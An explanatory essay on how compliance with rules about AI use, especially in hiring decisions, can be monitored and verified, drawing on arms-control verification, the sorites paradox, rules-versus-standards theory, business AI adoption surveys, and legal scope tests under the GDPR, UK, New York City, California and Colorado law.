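# Verifying rules on AI use when decisions are many, graded and hard to observe

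## What does it mean to verify a rule about AI use?

Rules on AI use govern what people and organisations may do with artificial intelligence in their work. They differ from rules on AI development, which govern how companies build AI systems. A university may forbid students to hand in AI-written essays, and a state may forbid employers to leave dismissals to AI. In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law of the second kind, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in 2027. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a ban on relying solely on AI systems to fire or discipline workers.

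It is easier to write a rule about AI use than to find out whether people follow it. For example, a manager can weigh an AI's advice or merely pass it on within a few seconds, and there may be no record of which they did.

AI use here means any case in which the output of an AI system enters a person's or an organisation's work. The definition is deliberately wide, covering both a corrected comma and an automatic dismissal. The provider is the organisation that makes or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional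 use. An employer that builds and uses its own tool for ranking CVs is both. When the provider and deployer are different organisations, the evidence is split between them, since the provider may hold the technical records while only the deployer can find out what its staff did with the output.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a rule says that no applicant may be rejected by AI alone. This rule is hypothetical but realistic. The version of the No Robo Bosses Act that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring as well as firing, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that he objected partly because the bill required notifications from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

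Monitoring is the collection of information about AI use over time. Under the invented rule, an employer might log every application, who opened it and when the rejection went out. Verification establishes whether the employer followed the rule, using evidence that does not rest on the employer's word alone. An inspector would question the recruiters and compare the log with records held by others, such as the provider's records or the emails that applicants received. Enforcement is the response if the employer broke the rule, and could be a fine or an order to look at the applications again. In California, the labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors handle enforcement, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

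Any of these activities can go on without the others. A company can log its hiring for years without anyone judging the logs, and an inspector can establish a violation that no one prosecutes. Nuclear control deliberately separates judging compliance from enforcing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges whether states comply and refers apparent breaches to other bodies, chiefly the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses that division as its model and does not cover enforcement.

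The vocabulary of verification comes largely from arms control, and the sources use it differently. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply, and monitoring as the means of obtaining that information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for the ability to detect non-compliance. The wider sense suits a workplace better, because an employer that kept the rule needs a way to show this when a rejected applicant complains, and a method that can only detect violations would not help. A declaration of compliance is not enough in either sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, likewise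 states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

Verification also requires someone to compare the evidence with the wording of the rule. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, lists five components of a verification regime: the treaty's language, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation of whether the results fit the language, and resolution of any dispute that follows. The language comes first because it determines what the monitors look for.

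A Cold War dispute shows how much verification can depend on the interpretation of a rule's terms. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, away from the periphery. The Soviet Union did not deny that the radar existed, but argued that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that included the site. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) count the case among the successes because the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. They also observe that many early disputes arose from vague treaty language and that compliance assessments are almost always a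 matter of judgement.

The word "alone" is the "periphery" of the hiring rule. If a recruiter approves a machine's rejection with one click, an inspector may know to the second when the recruiter clicked and still have to decide whether the machine acted alone.

### An employer with 10,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a month and has three recruiters. If each works 160 hours a month and does nothing but read applications, each application gets just under three minutes. The employer could use AI in five ways:

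- **Case A.** A spell-checker corrects the recruiters' letters.
- **Case B.** An AI system summarises each CV, and a recruiter decides.
- **Case C.** An AI system ranks the applicants, and the recruiters choose whom to interview.
- **Case D.** An AI system recommends rejections, and a recruiter approves each with a click.
- **Case E.** An AI system rejects applicants automatically.

Case A clearly follows the rule and case E breaks it. In the cases between them, the AI plays a growing part in the outcome, but a person is still involved. The AI supports a decision when its output informs a choice that a person still makes, and replaces the decision when its output determines the outcome, even if a person signs it off. Case B looks like support, and case D could be either, depending on what the recruiter does before clicking.

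### Three facts and their traces

To classify a case, a verifier may need to know whether anyone used AI, how much its output counted, and whether the person in charge could and would have decided otherwise. Checking compliance with SB 947 requires all three. Its review duties apply when an employer has used an automated system and relied on it "primarily", and a person must then corroborate the decision using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. Ordinary office software would probably leave the traces below, though a particular employer might keep more or fewer.

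| Case | Whether AI was used | How much its output counted | Whether the person could and would have decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Spell-checker | A software setting; usually nothing in the letter itself | No trace, and none needed: the decision came before the letter | No trace from the spell-checker, which leaves the recruiter's choice untouched |
| B. Summaries | Stored summaries and the provider's usage records, if the employer bought the tool | Whether the recruiter also opened the full CV, if the software records it | Access to the full CV; nothing on what a full reading would have changed |
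| C. Ranking | A score or position for every applicant | The match between rank and outcome, and the place on the list where recruiters stopped opening files | Permission to open any file, and the hours available; nothing on the files nobody opened |
| D. One-click approval | A stored recommendation beside each outcome | The match between recommendation and outcome | A name, a time and a working "decline" button; nothing on the thought behind the click |
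| E. Automatic rejection | System settings and a log of rejections | The settings, under which the output triggers the letter | The absence of any approval step |

Whether AI was used is the easiest thing to establish, provided that the employer bought the system. There will be a contract, an invoice and usually a log, and such records are good evidence of use. But a recruiter in case B can paste CVs into a chatbot on a private account, and the employer's files will look exactly as they would if the recruiter had read every CV unaided. The lack of a record is therefore poor evidence that AI was not used.

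Weight is harder to verify, as case C shows. A recruiter who spends fifteen minutes on each application can read 640 a month, so three recruiters can read 1,920. If they start at the top of the ranking and stop at the end of the month, the other 8,080 applicants fail without anyone reading their applications. The ranking determined those outcomes even though no system issued a rejection. An inspector who looked only at the interview stage would find three recruiters reading carefully and could miss the ranking's effect.

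The ICO, the British data protection regulator, warns in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (*What is ADM?*, last updated in March 2026) that an organisation that misidentifies the actual decision can more easily go wrong about whether a person was meaningfully involved at the right point. One of its examples is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. Sorting them on the system's prediction, with no meaningful human involvement, is already an automated decision, whatever a doctor does later. The ICO treats an AI summary of a meeting as usually out of scope. A CV summary is closer to the outcome than a meeting summary, because the recruiter may not consider a qualification that the summary leaves out.

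In cases C and D, it is also difficult to tell from the outcomes whether people reviewed the system's recommendations. Suppose the recruiters in case D approve every rejection the system recommends for a year. They may have read each file and agreed because the system is good, or they may have stopped reading the files early in the year.

The two stories differ in whether the recruiter could and would have decided otherwise, and the evidence for "could" is very different from the evidence for "would". Whether the recruiter could have decided otherwise depends mostly on working conditions. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example about dismissal in which software reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, and a human reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave. To discover this and act on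 it, the reviewer needs the file, some time and the authority to overrule the software. An inspector can check all three from access rights, workloads and staff instructions.

One recorded refusal is enough to show that a recruiter was able to refuse an AI's recommendation. But if she never received a bad recommendation, even a thousand logged approvals can't show whether she would have refused one. Finding that out requires a test or an inference from many cases at once.

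Anyone who can inspect the system can easily prove that case E violates the invented rule, but the employer can turn case E into case D by adding a button. If the system recommends 9,000 rejections a month and each click takes two seconds, the clicking takes five hours a month, shared among three people. It would then be arguable whether the employer had broken the rule, even though most applicants would get the same answer as before.

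### Why training runs are easier to verify

Much of the research on verifying AI rules is about large training runs, in which a developer fits a model to huge amounts of data, rather than AI use. Baker and colleagues study only activity on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Such activity has physical properties that a verifier can use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names five: computing power is necessary for the most capable models, detectable, excludable (an owner or a state can deny others access to it), quantifiable, and concentrated in few hands. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Most of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe rely on these properties. Satellites can detect a data centre's heat, grid data can reveal its power consumption, and customs records can trace its chips.

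Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If the verifier can account for all the large clusters of chips, and all of the clusters' time went to permitted work, they had no time left for a forbidden training run.

A large training run requires thousands of scarce chips, so a verifier can count the chips and account for their time. Everyday AI use requires only a person and an ordinary computer, and whether it broke the rule may depend on how carefully that person read the material. An employer can also account for all 10,000 applications it received, but its records would show 10,000 outcomes whether or not the recruiters read the files.

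Even the easier problem is still unsolved. Many of the devices that Baker and colleagues propose do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined adversary, and their study is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification built into chips, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

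Success at that scale would not carry over to the recruiters' office either. Baker and colleagues note that sensors measuring such things as a data centre's power draw could miss small deployments, whose effects could fall within the sensors' margins of error. Whistleblowers and staff interviews are also less useful, because a small deployment needs so few people, and the employer in the example has three. They add that security features in the chips, or devices that intercept the traffic between them, might work even for small deployments of the most advanced models. Those methods could establish which model produced the 10,000 summaries, but not whether anyone read anything beyond the summaries.

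The tolerance for error differs too. According to Podvig and Woolf, American and Soviet negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, and accepted that smaller ones might go undetected. Misjudging the size of a forbidden training run by one per cent matters little, because a run one per cent smaller than planned is still large. One per cent of the employer's applications is 100 people a month, and any of them rejected by AI alone gets none of the protection the rule was meant to give.

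## Why is AI use hard to monitor when it comes in degrees?

An inspector must decide which uses of AI break the rule before counting the applicants who were wrongly treated. This is hard to decide because an employer can move from a spell-checker (case A) to automatic rejection (case E) in steps so small that none of them looks like the point where AI began making the decisions.

### No natural threshold

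Suppose the employer changes its recruitment software once a month, in this order:

1. The software corrects the spelling in the recruiters' letters.
2. It suggests whole sentences.
3. It summarises each CV.
4. It highlights whatever in the summary bears on the job.
5. It adds a score.
6. It sorts the applicants by score.
7. It moves the lower half of the list to a second page.
8. It labels everyone on that page "recommended for rejection".
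9. It lets a recruiter approve the labels in batches of 50.
10. It sends the rejections after 24 hours unless a recruiter objects.
11. It sends them at once.

An employer that wanted to defend the last version could argue as follows:

- **Premise 1.** Version 1 follows the rule against rejecting applicants by AI alone.
- **Premise 2.** If any version follows the rule, so does the next one, because the difference is too small to turn a permitted practice into a forbidden one.
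- **Conclusion.** Version 11 follows the rule.

The conclusion is false, since version 11 is case E. Philosophers call arguments of this form sorites paradoxes, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the paradox, but in the employer's argument premise 1 is true and the conclusion is false, so premise 2 must fail somewhere on the list. An inspector still doesn't know where. An employer challenged over version 8 can truthfully reply that this version only added a label to a list that had existed for a month.

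The same reasoning also works backwards. If version 11 breaks the rule, so does version 10, which is hardly different, and after ten such steps the spell-checker breaks it too. When Governor Newsom complained that the 2025 bill covered innocuous tools, he was objecting to a line drawn too close to the spell-checker end of the list.

Gradual change also weakens monitoring. A monitor who compares each month with the month before will find ten minor updates. Comparing each month with the first would reveal the cumulative change, but only if someone recorded how the employer worked before the updates began.

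### Why a speed limit works

Lawmakers often set exact limits on things that vary by degree. A legislature can make it an offence to drive at 51 kilometres an hour but not at 50, even though nobody believes that driving becomes dangerous at exactly that point. It rejects premise 2 at one point by decree, without having to find a natural threshold, and drivers and courts can accept the result. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks vagueness makes rules on AI use impossible.

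A speed limit works because everyone agrees on what speed is, distance divided by time, and has an instrument to measure it. Police use radar guns, and a driver can check her speedometer to see whether she is breaking the law before the police can.

AI use has no such agreed quantity. Suppose there are two employers, each with three recruiters and 10,000 applications a month. At the first, an AI system ranks the applicants, and the recruiters read the top 1,920 applications for fifteen minutes each without seeing the scores. At the second, the system recommends an outcome for every applicant, and the recruiters spend just under three minutes on each file with the recommendation on the screen. The first employer uses AI more if the measure is how many people's applications nobody read, but the second uses it more if the measure is how many decisions involved a recruiter seeing the system's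 recommendation before forming her own view. A legislature could choose either measure, but they reflect different worries, and the list from A to E hides this by putting every use on a single scale.

There is also no instrument for measuring the degree of AI use. Software can record that a file was open for three minutes, but not whether the recruiter was reading it, and there is no unit for the weight she gave to a score. Impaired driving is similarly hard to measure, so drink-driving law uses a proxy, the alcohol in the driver's blood, which a machine can measure. Minutes per file could serve as a proxy for attention, but they are easier to fake than a blood test because a recruiter can leave a file open while she makes coffee.

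### Precise rules and broad standards

A law can limit drivers to 50 kilometres an hour, or it can require them to go no faster than is reasonable. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice between them, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

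Rules usually take more work to create than standards, but standards take more work to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires and a court has to work it out again when it judges past conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what that is. A recruiter who must spend three minutes on every file knows whether she has done so. If the law instead requires her involvement to be "meaningful", as data protection law does in some cases, she has to guess how a regulator would judge her involvement.

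Rules are more attractive when the same situation comes up often, because lawmakers do the work of writing the rule once and everyone saves effort each time it is used. An employer with 10,000 applications a month seems an ideal case, but the saving lasts only as long as the rule fits the technology. A rule written for version 6 of the software may not be useful for version 9, and lawmakers would then have to write a new one. Rapid change is therefore a reason to prefer a standard, even when there are many decisions.

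Precise rules also fit some cases badly. A recruiter may need less than three minutes to assess a nursing applicant with no nursing qualification, but more than that for someone whose career spans four countries. A three-minute minimum would also take slightly more hours than the three recruiters have. A table of minimum times for each type of job could fit more cases, but the employer would have to learn it and the inspector would have to determine which row applied. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard, because either can be simple or detailed.

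### Limits at conspicuous places

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling studied a different reason why some limits hold. Enemies at war can observe limits they have never negotiated, but each side has to guess where the other will stop, so the limit must be somewhere both can recognise. His best-known example is poison gas. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussion, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Rivers and national borders are geographical limits that both sides can recognise in the same way.

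Crossing a conspicuous limit is hard to excuse as a small step because it does not look like one. An employer that may let AI settle 30 per cent of its rejections will find it easy to defend 32 per cent, while one that may not use AI in rejections at all has no permitted amount to exceed slightly.

The most noticeable points on the list of eleven versions are mostly near the ends. One is "no AI", but a rule set there would forbid the spell-checker. Another is the point where rejections go out without any human action, but the one-click approval in case D would be enough to comply with a rule set there. The software gains most of its influence between versions 3 and 9, where the most noticeable point is probably version 5, when it first gives a person a numerical score. Even that point is less clear than it looks, because a summary that begins "weak candidate" does much the same without a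 number.

Schelling's limits also depend on each side noticing a breach. Soldiers notice when gas is used against them, but a rejected applicant cannot tell which version of the software produced the decision.

### Small decisions, updates and private accounts

Even if a rule drew a perfectly clear line, an inspector would still have to find the AI use, which is hard partly because it consists of many small acts by many people. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If each use takes five minutes, that is 18 uses a week for one person, and 1,800 for a hundred people with the same habits. An inspector can ask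 a developer's managers about a large training run because they approved it, but nobody approves each of these small uses, and the people involved may forget them within days.

Suppliers also add AI features to software that an organisation already has. Version 3 of the recruitment software could come as an update that puts a "summarise" button beside each CV. The employer would not have bought anything or reviewed a new supplier, and any list it kept of its AI systems would be out of date. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had gone through the bank's training programme. Of the owners who used AI, 54 per cent used features built into existing software, such as the accounting program QuickBooks. These owners are not typical of small businesses, and the figure can include only those who had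 noticed that the features were AI.

Private accounts remove the remaining records of AI use. In the same survey, 73 per cent of the AI users relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month, so an auditor would find few large invoices. Some staff also hide their use of these tools from their employer. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), about 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on their employees' use of it. Those businesses would struggle even to say which private use was unauthorised.

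National surveys give a rough idea of how much AI use employers may be missing. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put adoption at about 18 per cent of American firms at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Much of the gap comes from firm size, because a large company that uses AI counts as one firm but may employ thousands of users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights each firm by its employment, which raises the figure from 18 to 32 per cent. Even though this counts every employee of an AI-using firm as a user, the result is still nine points below the share of individuals who reported use. Some of the remaining gap could come from people who use AI at firms that report none, but some could also arise because the surveys used different questions and respondents,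 so the gap suggests unreported use without measuring it.

The last obstacle is that people use the same tool for trivial and important tasks. A recruiter can ask a chatbot to correct a letter and, five minutes later, to choose between two finalists for a job. The subscription, login and session length may be identical. An inspector could tell the tasks apart by reading what the recruiter typed, but would also see applicants' personal details and much else unrelated to the inspection.

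The Goldman Sachs survey suggests that businesses are already using AI for more consequential work. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AI-using businesses that wrote marketing content with AI fell from 74 to 65 per cent, while the share that used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent. A monitor who only counted the businesses that used AI would have missed this shift.

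### How the definition changes the count

The U.S. Census Bureau tries to count AI use by asking a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses out of a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau has changed the question twice in a year. The table combines early survey figures taken from the survey by EIG, an American think tank, with the later series from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

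| What the Bureau asked about | When | Share of businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | Until autumn 2025 | 4.6% in early 2024; 10% in September 2025 |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | From November 2025 | 17.3% in mid-November 2025; 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | From 19 October 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 |

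The figure rose by 7.3 points between September and November 2025, when the Bureau broadened the question, and by another 7.3 points over the following eleven months, when the wording stayed the same. Some firms may have started using AI that autumn, but most of the first jump must come from the new question. Among companies with at least 250 employees, Willison found that the share answering yes rose from about 12 per cent in September 2025 to about 30 per cent in February 2026.

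The Bureau worded its original question narrowly to leave out trivial uses of AI. The question concerned AI in production, as opposed to simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by a company that sells financial software to businesses, objected that a software firm may not know whether it produces "goods or services", and that the question missed finance, sales and customer service. It also missed hiring. A furniture maker that rejected every applicant automatically, as in case E, could truthfully have answered no, because it did not use AI to make furniture. Under the broader question it would answer yes, but so would a furniture maker that used AI only to draft an email, so the answers do not distinguish consequential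 uses from trivial ones.

In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with President Trump's order to federal agencies, not for any reason to do with measurement. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that in the first results afterwards, the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. No one has shown that the new name caused the rise. The Bureau also replaced the examples in the question at about the same time, which may have contributed.

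A survey with a fixed question can still show a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. Firms evidently understood the question in much the same way both times. The level is less reliable because it depends heavily on what counts as use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for the same month. The two sources may differ in the kinds of firms they cover as well as in their definitions. A regulator asking whether AI use was "widespread" could find support for either answer.

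### When reasonable steps add up

So far the question has been whether one employer has broken a rule on AI use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many organisations could each adopt AI for good reasons and together leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and the state.

The paper first argues that these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people's work and thought. A strike has force because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, strikes lose their force, wages shrink, and people lose power as consumers. Competition drives this change, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that does not. Politics may not correct it, because companies that grow rich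 from AI can use their money to influence the rules. At the extreme, people could struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but gradually lose their say in economic decisions, and growth may conceal the loss.

Every employer in a country could follow its hiring rule exactly while people's influence over the economy as a whole declined, and an inspector who checked the employers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Overfishing is similar, in that no single boat depletes the fish stocks. This problem differs from that of the eleven versions of the software, which came from a vague word.

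The argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across nearly all mental work. Firms reported little sign of this by early 2026. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. That is evidence against rapid displacement so far, but it is weak evidence about AI's influence over decisions, since the employer with three recruiters could keep all three on the payroll while it moved from version 3 of its software to version 9.

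*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues against using AI adoption figures to track the danger. The figures are available and rising, but they do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who write all their code with AI may be getting exactly the software they want. The post contrasts an artist who can carry out a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from what comes out. Both use a tool, but the artist has more control over the result. Similarly, two employers might both tell the Census Bureau that they use AI when their recruiters use it very differently. A recruiter who uses summaries to find good candidates with unusual careers may have gained influence over who gets hired, while one who approves batches of 50 has probably lost it.

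*Gradual Disempowerment* is about the loss of influence, not adoption as such, so the objection does not refute it. But the objection does mean that 25 per cent of businesses using AI is not evidence of disempowerment without information about how they use it. The post suggests interviewing the people who work with the systems, and sending overseers examples they should flag, to see whether they are approving decisions without checking them. A commenter replied that such tests would catch many failures but miss those that come from the institution around the overseer. For example, a recruiter may flag every planted error, but the job may still go to someone else before anyone acts on her warning.

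## Where does the law draw the line between supporting and replacing a decision?

Lawmakers have drawn the line at different points between spell-checking and automatic rejection. A rule's scope test determines whether the rule covers a given AI use. In European data protection law and California's privacy regulations, the test depends mostly on what a person did before the decision took effect. In New York City and Colorado, it depends on how much the system's output counted toward the decision, and in the EU's AI Act, it depends on the task the system performs.

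The laws also impose different duties. An employer covered by New York City's law must commission a yearly bias audit and tell applicants about the tool. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal ground to automate the decision at all. A law with a wider scope can therefore impose milder duties.

### Tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example, so Article 22 plainly covers case E, in which an AI system rejects applicants automatically.

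According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person approved it. An employer therefore cannot escape the article just by adding an approval button. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

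The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender that made the decision could not explain it and the agency that could explain it had made no decision.

The ruling closes that gap, but makes the law harder to verify. Whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision depends on what happens inside the banks that buy it. Similarly, if a company ranked applicants for the employer in case C, its ranking could count as a decision if the recruiters drew strongly on it, but only the employer would have the evidence. The court did not say how strongly a bank or employer must draw on a score for it to count. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always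 led to refusal, but an inspector could find the same pattern at a bank whose staff checked every score and found it sound.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which treat a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Employers may now automate significant decisions more freely, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits for decisions that rest even partly on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, both of which a CV can reveal.

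The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The button in case D provides that opportunity, so even rejections that a recruiter approved in two seconds would not count as entirely automated under this test. An inspector could apply it by looking at the software, but would also have to find out what the recruiter did to apply the ordinary British test.

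The British data protection regulator listed what it would expect of her in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
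- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

An employer can document the timing, authority and training. It is much harder to document whether the recruiter took the relevant data into account, though the ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved. Under the Act, anyone judging her involvement must also consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. A recruiter who approves a prediction of job performance therefore has more to do than a manager who checks a list of late arrivals. The guidance treats the manager's involvement as meaningful because he reviews the clocking-in data before he issues a warning.

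The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so an employer cannot meet them with occasional spot checks. If the three recruiters carefully checked 500 of 10,000 automated decisions, the other 9,500 would still have no meaningful human involvement. A regulator can still inspect by sampling, because it can learn a good deal about all 10,000 decisions from 500 of them.

Human review after the decision does not count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the decision. The ICO treats those decisions as automated. Likewise, an employer in case E could not take its rejections out of scope by promising to read appeals.

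The guidance also leaves some automatic outcomes outside the scope. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the system that refuses the others is only applying a human decision. By the same reasoning, software that rejects every nursing applicant without a nursing licence may be applying the employer's rule, while software that predicts who would make a good nurse is making the decision itself. Applicants rejected by either kind of software could receive identical letters, so an inspector would need to know how the software reached its answer.

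These criteria may change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq reported that final guidance was due in the summer. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising that the regulator published on 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. This suggests the guidance was unfinished, although the phrase could refer to other documents, such as the statutory code of practice expected in 2027.

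Under Article 22D, ministers may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. In Kaplow's terms, this would let them replace parts of a standard with rules after seeing how employers behave, without a new Act.

California also requires more than nominal human involvement, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains in a comparison with Colorado for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. From 1 January 2027, the state's regulations apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means making a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

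A covered business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But some hiring tools are exempt if the employer uses them solely to assess how well applicants could do the job and they work without unlawful discrimination. Even an employer that admits to case E may therefore not have to offer applicants either option.

### Tests of weight

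A recruiter may read every file and still give the machine's score more weight than anything she read. New York City's Local Law 144 tries to cover such cases by applying to a hiring tool that "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making" (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Screening counts as an employment decision, so the employer in case C could not object that the ranking came before the real choice.

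The city's rules limit the phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on a simplified output (such as a score or ranking), gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The weights can be compared precisely if the employer uses a formula. Suppose it marks applicants out of 100, with 40 marks for the AI score, 35 for an interview and 25 for experience. The law covers the tool because the AI score has the greatest weight. But the employer could merge the interview and experience into one criterion, "recruiter's assessment", worth 60 marks. The AI score would then no longer have the greatest weight, though no applicant's total would change. Without a formula there may be no weights to compare, because a recruiter who reads a CV with a score beside it does not assign a percentage to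 each.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies a similar idea to US government agencies. It requires extra safeguards when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. In the marking example, the 40 marks could count as a principal basis because they are the largest share, or not count because they are less than half.

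Colorado's threshold is lower. A 2024 law would have covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers systems that "materially influence" such decisions. A system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a negligible one, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

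Human review does not in itself take a tool out of the Act's scope, because the Act has no general exception for it, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law firm expects most screening tools to be more than negligible factors, since otherwise there would be no reason to use them.

The legislature let the Colorado Department of Law clarify the test, and in August 2026 the department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a negligible factor. The first covered only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". The second covered any factor that was not "substantial", which would have brought back the repealed phrase. It also allowed a factor to be negligible because others had played a much larger role. If an AI score counted for 20 marks and a recruiter's score for 80, the AI score would probably be in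 scope under the first definition but could be out of scope under the second.

For a verifier, the more important proposal was a presumption that accompanied both definitions. An output would be presumed to influence a decision if three things were true:

1. It was a ranking, score, recommendation or similar result about the applicant.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it, or the employer used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
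3. The outcome was consistent with it.

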